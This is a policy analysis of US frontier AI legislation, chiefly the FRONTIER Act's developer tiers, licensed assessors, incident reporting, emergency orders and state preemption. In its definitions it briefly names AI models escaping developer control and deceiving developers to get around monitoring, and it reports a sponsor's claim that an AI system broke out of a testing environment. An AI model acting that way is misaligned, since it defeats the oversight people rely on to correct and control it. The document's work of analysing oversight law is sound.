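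These rules will affect companies mainly when they sell to the government. If the Pentagon's framework requires records of how a model was trained, a developer that kept none may lose the contract. Section 6602 also provides for standard contract terms, which WilmerHale highlights for suppliers. These terms would cover data rights and reduce agencies' dependence on any one company's secrets. But the act offers them to agency heads only "for consideration", so each agency can decide whether to use them. The NSA's guidance would bind a company only if a contract included it, which the Pentagon could arrange through the contractor standards in section 1513.

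Americans for Responsible Innovation supports this approach. It argues that the Pentagon's use of AI is spreading too fast for improvised oversight, that section 1533 gives assessment a lasting basis, and that the department should prepare for AGI before it arrives. The argument for preparing early is persuasive because officials with urgent work tend to neglect anything that might happen in five years. The claim about section 1533 is fair because, although the assessment team ends in 2030, the Pentagon must name a successor and report to Congress on it for three more years. The steering committee, however, closes at the end of 2027 with no successor.

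On the political right, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also supported the steering committee and the defences against theft, including both in *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. The sections probably drew such broad support partly because they require little of companies.

### What officials have delivered

The act required the Pentagon to set up the steering committee by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on it within 60 days. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the committee had been set up or had met. They do not treat this as a sign of failure, since the act does not require the Pentagon to announce either step.

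Congress should know more about the assessment team, because the Pentagon had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of setting it up. If the Pentagon created the team on the last permitted day, the briefing was due by 1 July. The act does not require the Pentagon to make that briefing public. Intelligence officials have until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that several agencies could share. The NSA's guidance and the testing standards in section 6603 have no deadline.

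There is some reason to worry that agencies will not form the groups Congress orders. A year before this act, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to form a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. In their joint statement on the FY2026 intelligence act, the two intelligence committees complained that the group still did not exist and that the intelligence agencies had not responded to repeated questions about it. The committees ordered it again, with a deadline of 30 days.

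The intelligence committees have proposed changes to the AI provisions. In May 2026 the Senate committee reported the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which would revise the agencies' AI testing policies and the functions of the NSA's AI centre. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would expand the centre's role and sharply increase funding for the agencies' use of frontier models.

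## The FRONTIER Act: what it would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to every developer of a frontier model, whereas the security rules in the FY2026 defence act apply only to companies that do business with the Pentagon. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from July 2026, describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it on 9 September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

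The Act would require developers to report on their models and on serious incidents. Larger developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government, to judge whether they manage that risk well enough. Developers would not have to wait for a government test or permit before releasing a model, and the Commerce Secretary could halt a model only in an emergency.

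### Which models and which harms

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A foundation model learns from broad data and can handle many kinds of task, so a model built only to design proteins would not qualify as a frontier model, however much computing its developer used.

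The figure includes later training as well as the original run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the Act applies.

The Act is less clear about a start-up that retrains a very large model it has downloaded. If officials add the original developer's computing to the start-up's, a ten-person firm would count as a frontier developer. The wording allows but does not require that reading. The consequences would be milder than under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the government would require only reports from a firm that small.

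A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
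- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escapes the control of its developer or user

These causes exclude some large harms. If a criminal gang directs a model at every step of a $2 billion fraud, the model has acted under human oversight and has not helped with a weapon, so the risk of that fraud is not catastrophic under the Act's definition. The single-incident rule could also exclude large harms. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $20,000 from each of 60,000 bank accounts, the total would be $1.2 billion, but officials would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 60,000.

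The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and information available in much the same form from sources other than foundation models. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Act does not cover lost jobs or damage to civil liberties.

### Three sizes of developer

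Any company that has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on the company's gross revenue and its spending on AI development, which includes training, security and evaluation. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
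| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly audit, quarterly summaries on internal use, registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a tier. A firm with $6 billion in revenue over the past 36 months and $8 billion spent on developing AI would meet the $5 billion revenue threshold for a very large developer, but not the $10 billion spending threshold. It would meet both thresholds for a large developer, so it would need a framework and an auditor, but not an IVO.

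The firm might not stay in that tier for long, because under the Act the totals cover a moving window and are recalculated on the first day of every month. If each new month adds $450 million of spending and the month it replaces had only $50 million, the total rises by $400 million a month and reaches $10 billion after five months.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and praised it for tying coverage to investment in AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The spending test works well for limiting the bill to those companies, since it exempts almost every start-up.

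The revenue test is harder to defend. A research company could raise $15 billion from investors, spend $12 billion of it on AI and earn only $40 million in revenue. It would then be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework, hire an auditor or tell anyone about the risks of using its models internally, even though it could be training one of the most capable models in the world. Outsiders would know very little about its models because it would have few customers. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap without affecting small firms, which do not spend $1 billion on AI.

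The totals include a developer's affiliates, so that a company cannot leave a tier by moving its research into another firm that it owns. But the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly. This looks like a drafting error, but if a court followed the literal wording, a company could leave a tier by moving its research into such a subsidiary.

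Officials could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, which officials would have no power to do.

### Reports to a new office

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would do most of the government's work under the Act. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive the reports, and license and oversee the IVOs. The main rules and reporting systems would be due within 180 days of the Act becoming law.

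*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an analysis from August 2026, points out that the Under Secretary's post exists only because of one line in the Act's definitions. The Commerce Secretary would fill it without a Senate vote. The Act gives the office no authorised funding and no special power to hire experts, both of which the Great American AI Act draft offered CAISI. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could fund the office separately, but an official who has to find staff and write several complicated sets of rules in six months would probably miss the deadline.

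Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover practical matters, including the model's intended uses, restrictions and languages. It would also have to describe any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, their results and the extent of outside involvement. But only large developers would need a framework, so a smaller one could leave this part of the report, the most important, nearly empty.

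A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how the developer offers a model, one that calls for a new risk assessment. Publishing the weights is one example, and adding a feature can be another. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for what counts, because companies change their models constantly and readers would learn little from a report on every small update.

A developer may black out trade secrets, details of its security and anything that would endanger the public, but it has to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version. If it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, for example to a few organisations that defend power grids, it can delay publishing the report until a wider release, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report at once. A developer may not knowingly mislead readers in a transparency report, but a reasonable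 statement made in good faith is allowed even if it turns out to be wrong.

The Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

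A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a security team notices odd network traffic on Monday but cannot tell until noon on Wednesday that a copy of the weights has been taken out of the company's network, the report is due by noon on Saturday. This gives the company time to investigate, but also some room to argue about when the 72 hours began.

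If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The Act words this as an exception to the 72-hour rule, so a developer could claim that telling the agency replaces the report to the Under Secretary. That would be strange for the most dangerous incidents, and one more sentence in the bill would prevent it.

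Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the bill, said when she introduced it that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called this the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The developer would probably have to report such an escape as a loss of control, although the Act does not define that term. The public might still not hear about it, because reports are confidential and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress, due from January 2028, would contain only anonymous, combined information. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports.

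Members of the public may also report incidents confidentially. An employee who thought a company was hiding an incident could report it this way, but the Act adds no protection against being dismissed for doing so. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may ignore reports from anyone else.

### A published framework and a yearly audit

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The deadline would be one year after the Act becomes law or 90 days after the company first counts as large, whichever is later. Several companies already publish similar documents voluntarily, and the Act would make the promises in them legally enforceable.

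The framework must set out the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer tests for them, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework must also cover outside assessors, incident response and the internal management that makes sure staff follow the rules.

The framework must also explain how the developer protects unpublished weights from theft and tampering. The Act itself sets no security standard, whereas section 1513 of the FY2026 defence act sets one for its strictest tier. A framework that listed only passwords and a locked server room would still address weight protection, so the level of security would depend largely on the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would have to write for frameworks.

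Those requirements also matter because a company that faces fines for breaking its own promises has a motive to promise less. It can also change the framework whenever it likes, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. Without firm minimum requirements, a developer that was about to miss a safety test could drop the test, release the model and justify the change up to 30 days later.

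An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other beyond the auditor's fee, which could not depend on the results. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the company could require the auditor to work on company premises or take no notes. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

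The audit covers compliance with the framework. If a framework requires two biologists to spend a week trying to get dangerous answers out of each new model, the auditor checks that they did so, but does not have to judge whether the testing needed more biologists or more time.

Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put almost no restrictions on internal use. Officials would at least learn from the summary that a company was running a powerful unreleased model on its own research, and what could go wrong.

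Finally, a large developer would have to register to develop, release or operate a frontier model. It would file its name, addresses, contact people and main owners, renew the filing every year and pay a fee. A private company would have to name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the previous five years. This would help officials notice foreign investors. Registration would not be a licence to build AI, because the Act gives the Under Secretary no stated power to reject a complete filing.

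### Licensing the assessors

A very large developer would need an IVO as well as an auditor. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and response to the risks it finds are good enough. In the example of the two biologists, the IVO, rather than the auditor, would ask whether two are enough. The IVO's work would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

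To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan to the Under Secretary describing the tests and methods it would use, how it would recommend corrections and check on them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. An IVO may hire specialists, such as a laboratory that tests knowledge of pathogens, but remains responsible for what they do.

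Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this arrangement because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model and promotes it, hopes for a competitive market in which licensed organisations keep improving their methods. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed statutory test, because a law that named particular hacking tests in 2026 could be useless by 2028, while an IVO could switch to harder ones within weeks.

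Under competition, a strict IVO could lose its client to a lenient one, because the developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it. Nothing in the Act stops a developer from changing IVOs after a bad report, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could use them to limit such changes. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the market was working and whether IVOs were independent.

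The risk of losing its licence gives an IVO an opposing incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have had adequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended a proper correction, which the developer failed to make. An IVO therefore has a strong reason to put its concerns in writing. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, obsolete methods and loss of independence.

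A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within one year of the Under Secretary licensing the first IVO with room for a client, or within 90 days of becoming very large, whichever is later. If officials finished the rules in six months and issued the first such licence six months after that, developers could wait until two years after the Act became law to hire an IVO. The first regular report might arrive six months later. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never take effect.

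### Weighing benefits against risk

IVOs would judge developers against what the Act calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $200 billion of damage. The expected loss is $2 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so on a simple comparison the safeguards are acceptable. But most people would probably not want a company to run a 1 per cent risk of such a disaster every year.

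Suppose a further safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the chance of an attack, reducing the expected loss by $1 billion a year. Any sensible regulator would want that safeguard, but the developer could pass the test without it because the benefits already outweighed the risk. A better test would also cover whether the developer had left out safeguards that cost little compared with the harm they would prevent.

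The definition is loose enough for an IVO to be stricter than this, for example by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. The Under Secretary could require that in the minimum standards for assessments. But an IVO could instead be very generous, because the Act does not explain how to compare deaths with money, or whether a company's profits count as benefits in the same way as a new medicine. Estimates of benefits would also come largely from developers, who tend to be optimistic about their products.

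Nobody knows the chance of an AI-assisted attack to within a factor of ten, so the calculation would rarely be as neat as in the example. The same model looks very safe if the chance is 0.1 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $200 million, and very dangerous if it is 10 per cent, which gives $20 billion. An IVO would probably spend most of its effort checking whether particular safeguards work, and the formula would matter mainly when the developer disputed the IVO's conclusion.

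### After a bad finding

An IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. For example, it might find that a company's safeguards against biological weapons fail when users write in Welsh. It might then recommend retraining the safeguards and, until that is done, blocking detailed Welsh-language questions about pathogens.

On day 0, the company and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, so the company cannot keep it from the government. By day 14, the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The company agrees to retrain the safeguards within four months but refuses to block any questions in the meantime.

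The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is adequate. By day 21, it replies that four months is too long to leave the gap open. By day 30, the company must send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If an official thinks the company has redacted too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within another 30 days.

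If new information overturns an IVO's earlier conclusion, for instance because an update has given the model an unexpected ability, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. The report starts a shorter timetable.

| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| The company describes its response to the IVO | By day 14 | By day 7 |
| The IVO gives its opinion | By day 21 | By day 14 |
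| The company reports to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |

After day 30, the Act gives the government few ways to make the company do more. The company has met every deadline, and no provision plainly orders it to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could demand another assessment to check whether the company had kept its promise about retraining. The Under Secretary must also write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", and could try to use those rules to make some recommendations compulsory. But the list of breaches that carry a fine does not mention those rules, so the company could challenge a fine in court.

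Fathom supports the bill but wants this changed. It asks Congress to give the government more ways to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The request seems well founded. A modest power to order a correction within a set period, with a quick appeal, would give the government an option between a published report and a complete halt.

The company would still have reasons to listen. A published opinion that its protection against biological weapons was inadequate would worry customers and investors. If someone later exploited this weakness, victims who sued could cite the dated warning that the company had ignored, and the Act gives developers no immunity from such lawsuits.

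If the IVO thinks the gap poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, without waiting for any of these dates.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover all three tiers of developer, and the Secretary could use it without a referral from an IVO. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act against that official's advice.

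The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the catastrophe need not be. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon arguably presents such a risk today, even if nobody is planning to make one. The sponsors probably had something more urgent in mind, but the wording would support a Secretary who wanted to use the power widely.

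The Secretary could order restrictions short of a ban, such as keeping a model from the general public but letting hospitals use it, or allowing its release once the developer had added a particular safeguard. The order would normally also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by retraining and renaming the model.

An emergency order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but it would not clearly bind an unrelated person who had downloaded the weights before the order and ran them independently. Emergency orders are therefore a much weaker remedy for models whose weights are already public.

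The process has two stages. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the same two stages and adds that the Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed.

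A developer has 10 days to request a Commerce Department hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. A final order issued on day 45 would last until day 135 unless the Secretary renewed it.

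No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never be able to challenge its factual basis. For a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model, 45 days off the market would cost about $1.2 billion. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but one could be enough to spoil a launch.

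There is a serious reason to delay court review. If a model was about to help someone release a pathogen, a judge who paused the order for two weeks to read the papers could allow terrible harm. A compromise would be to let a court review any provisional order afterwards, even one that had lapsed. That would not slow the government in an emergency, and it would discourage a Secretary from using short orders to punish a company.

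Developers would challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The court could set it aside if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges check whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. They do not decide for themselves how dangerous the model is, so a carefully explained order would usually survive.

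The Secretary would have to send every order to the relevant committees of Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the White House tried to delay a release on that ground by other means.

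### Penalties and immunity

| Breach | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to register properly | $10,000 a day |
| Breaking the rules on frameworks, audits, transparency or incident reports | $1 million per violation per day |
| Breaking the rules on IVO assessments | $1 million per violation per day |
| Disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day |

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an emergency order, or wilfully gets someone else to disobey one, could also go to prison for up to ten years and pay a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine for failing to register is only $3.65 million a year, which a company that spends $1 billion on AI could easily afford. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the court would face much more serious consequences.

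The Act would stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects, but state attorneys general who opt in could sue over everything in the table except emergency orders. They could not sue over violations that the US Attorney General was already suing over, and a later federal case would put theirs on hold. States could act when the federal government did not, but a federal government that wanted to protect a company could sue it first and settle cheaply.

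The drafting is careless in places. The list of IVO rules that carry a fine includes a subsection that places no duty on developers, but leaves out the duty to show officials the unredacted assessment report. A court could still order the company to hand over the report. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes other broken cross-references. A committee could easily correct all of these errors.

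IVOs would face much less legal risk than developers. If a model that an IVO assessed contributes to a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO for the losses, provided that it was licensed when it made the assessment. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The Act borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The victim also cannot demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO has had a chance to get the case dismissed.

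If an IVO carelessly skipped half its tests and approved a company's safeguards, and the company's model then shut down a port, causing $3 billion of damage but no injuries, the port's owner could not sue the IVO. The owner could not sue even if the IVO had skipped the tests deliberately, because the exception covers only death and injury. The Act also forbids IVOs to lie in their reports but sets no fine, so the main punishment would be the loss of the licence.

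IVOs need some protection from liability. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from a contract, and no organisation of that size could pay for a catastrophe or easily insure against one. Without immunity, the most careful organisations might be the first to refuse the work. But Fathom describes the IVOs it wants as "accountable for real-world outcomes", and an IVO that can lose only its licence is not very accountable. Congress could instead make careless IVOs pay damages up to a fixed limit, such as several times their fee, which an insurer could cover.

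## The FRONTIER Act: the dispute over it and its progress

In return for its federal duties, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from writing their own rules for AI developers on outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Developers would gain a single set of rules, and the duties would apply in every state, including the many that have passed no frontier AI law.

The case for a single set of rules is fairly strong for frontier models. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build separate versions for California and Illinois. It has to satisfy the strictest state, whose voters then in effect set policy for the whole country. But if the federal rules turn out to be weak, states could not impose stricter ones. The dispute is largely about whether the federal duties are worth the state powers that Congress would take away.

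### Earlier attempts, without federal duties

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, with no federal safety rules in their place. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, but everything in it has to affect federal money, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

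The White House tried again to preempt state AI laws through the FY2026 defence bill, but negotiators left preemption out. Some Republicans had wanted any compromise to let states protect children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress.

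In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and arguing that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and their control over where companies build data centres and how state agencies use AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

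The FY2027 defence bill, still unsettled on 9 December 2026, is another possible vehicle for preemption.

### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

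The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than these laws in some ways. Its deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's, and none of the three states requires an assessor like an IVO. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea.

In other ways the Act would be weaker. For example, a developer with revenue of $600 million a year that spends $250 million a year on AI must publish a framework in California and New York. Its AI spending over 36 months would be $750 million, below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for a large developer. If the Act became law, the company would no longer have to publish a framework, and it would not need an auditor.

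### What changed between June and July

The bill began as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered jobs, education, cybersecurity and research, but the Future of Privacy Forum judged in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the frontier rules mattered most to many developers.

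On 23 July the sponsors introduced those rules as a separate 74-page bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By then, the plan to write CAISI into law had moved to another Obernolte bill.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a frontier model and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Trains a frontier model |
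| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| Who needs an IVO | Every large developer | Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
| Office in charge | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Emergency orders to halt a model | No | Yes |
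| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| State laws it would block | Laws on the development of any AI model | Duties on developers in three subject areas |
| End date | Three years after enactment | None |

Fewer companies would need an IVO under the July bill than under the draft. For example, a developer with $2 billion of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending each year would have needed one under the draft. Under the July bill, its 36-month spending would be $6 billion, so it would need only an auditor, and nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its framework was good enough.

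The sponsors also changed which events a developer must report. The draft counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. Read literally, this definition would have included every successful jailbreak, and the office in charge might have received thousands of reports a week. The July bill drops this category and adds deception by a model and harm from a catastrophe. The change makes the reports more manageable, but officials would no longer hear about a serious safeguard failure that caused no harm.

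The whistleblower section would have protected employees and contractors who reported a breach of federal AI law, with double back pay for anyone wrongly dismissed. It would not have covered an employee who reported a danger that broke no law. Its removal still matters because much of the Act depends on companies reporting their own problems, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has hidden one.

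### The two preemption clauses

Under the June draft, no state could have kept or enforced a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before release, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough. The clause would not have affected general laws, ordinary lawsuits or rules on AI products after their release.

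The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosing how developers manage catastrophic risks, and what their tests found
- audits and other outside checks on that work, including any certificate a developer would need before release
- reporting safety and security incidents to government

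States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. They could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

The July clause is narrower than the June draft's. For example, the June draft would have blocked a state law forbidding AI developers to train models on patients' medical records, because such a law regulates development. The July bill would leave that law in force, because the law does not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

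The July clause is clearer than the June draft, though, and more damaging to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper thought the June draft could preempt all three. But that draft allowed state rules about events after release, so the states could have defended their incident-reporting rules on that ground. The July bill expressly bars states from regulating incident reporting.

Oddly, under the Act a state could not make a developer publish its safety tests, but it might be able to tell the developer which safeguards to install. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. A similar law would not clearly fall under any of the three areas, although it would burden developers far more than a disclosure rule does. Developers could argue in court that it conflicted with the Act's purpose,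 but a judge might well reply that Congress had listed what it wanted to block and had left this out.

The word "new" is also a problem because it could mean either obligations that go beyond the federal ones or obligations that a state creates after the Act becomes law. SB 53 would survive under the second reading, which is surely not what the sponsors intend. They could remove the ambiguity by naming a date or deleting the word.

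### Who wants the bargain

Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the sponsors say in a summary that it would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He and Trahan put more weight on safety when they released the June draft. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in a joint article quoted by DLA Piper. This argument is strongest for residents of states without a frontier law, because Californians already have some protection and would exchange it for a federal version.

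The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, but Trahan and two other Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, supported it. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The headline overstates the draft's effect, because the draft expressly left in place general consumer law and state rules on AI products already on the market.

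Unions have less at stake in the July bill than in the draft. Under the July bill, states could still regulate how employers use AI to hire or monitor workers, but it leaves out the draft's workforce provisions. Those would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in certain mass layoffs, and improved federal forecasts for the occupations most likely to be affected.

One safety organisation told Roll Call that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill moves some way towards both, with its shorter list of blocked subjects and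 its emergency orders. But it also makes the preemption permanent and requires fewer companies to have an IVO, so someone who shared the institute's concerns could reasonably still hesitate to support it.

Developers have taken different positions on preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban that year and endorsed SB 53. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, planned to spend millions of dollars against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Trade groups have generally wanted national rules. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the 2025 ban, and Chamber of Progress has asked the incoming Congress for federal safety standards.

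State officials from both parties have opposed preemption when it came without federal rules. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress that it would be irresponsible to block state action while Congress itself failed to act. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses their objection because it would set federal rules and let state attorneys general receive developers' reports and sue over most violations, though Congress, not the states, would write those rules.

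The Act would give the White House only part of what it asked for in March. States could still regulate some aspects of AI development, and a system of licensed assessors who must report every six months is hard to call minimally burdensome. The Act would also restrict the president's power to hold back a model. The administration therefore has reasons to prefer a different bill, even though it has wanted preemption for longer than most members of Congress.

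### Is the preemption too broad?

Timing is the clearest weakness in the preemption clause. The clause has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the Act became law, while most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the Act on 1 March 2027, California could no longer require incident reports from that day, but the Commerce Department would have until late August to set up a system for receiving federal ones. Large developers would not need a federal framework until March 2028, and in the meantime neither government could require a company to publish one, unless a court decided that SB 53 was not "new". The largest developers might not need an IVO until 2029.

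The gap could last longer if the new office had no money or staff, because the Act's preemption does not depend on the federal rules being ready. Congress could fix this by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect. Developers would lose very little, because they are already complying with California's law.

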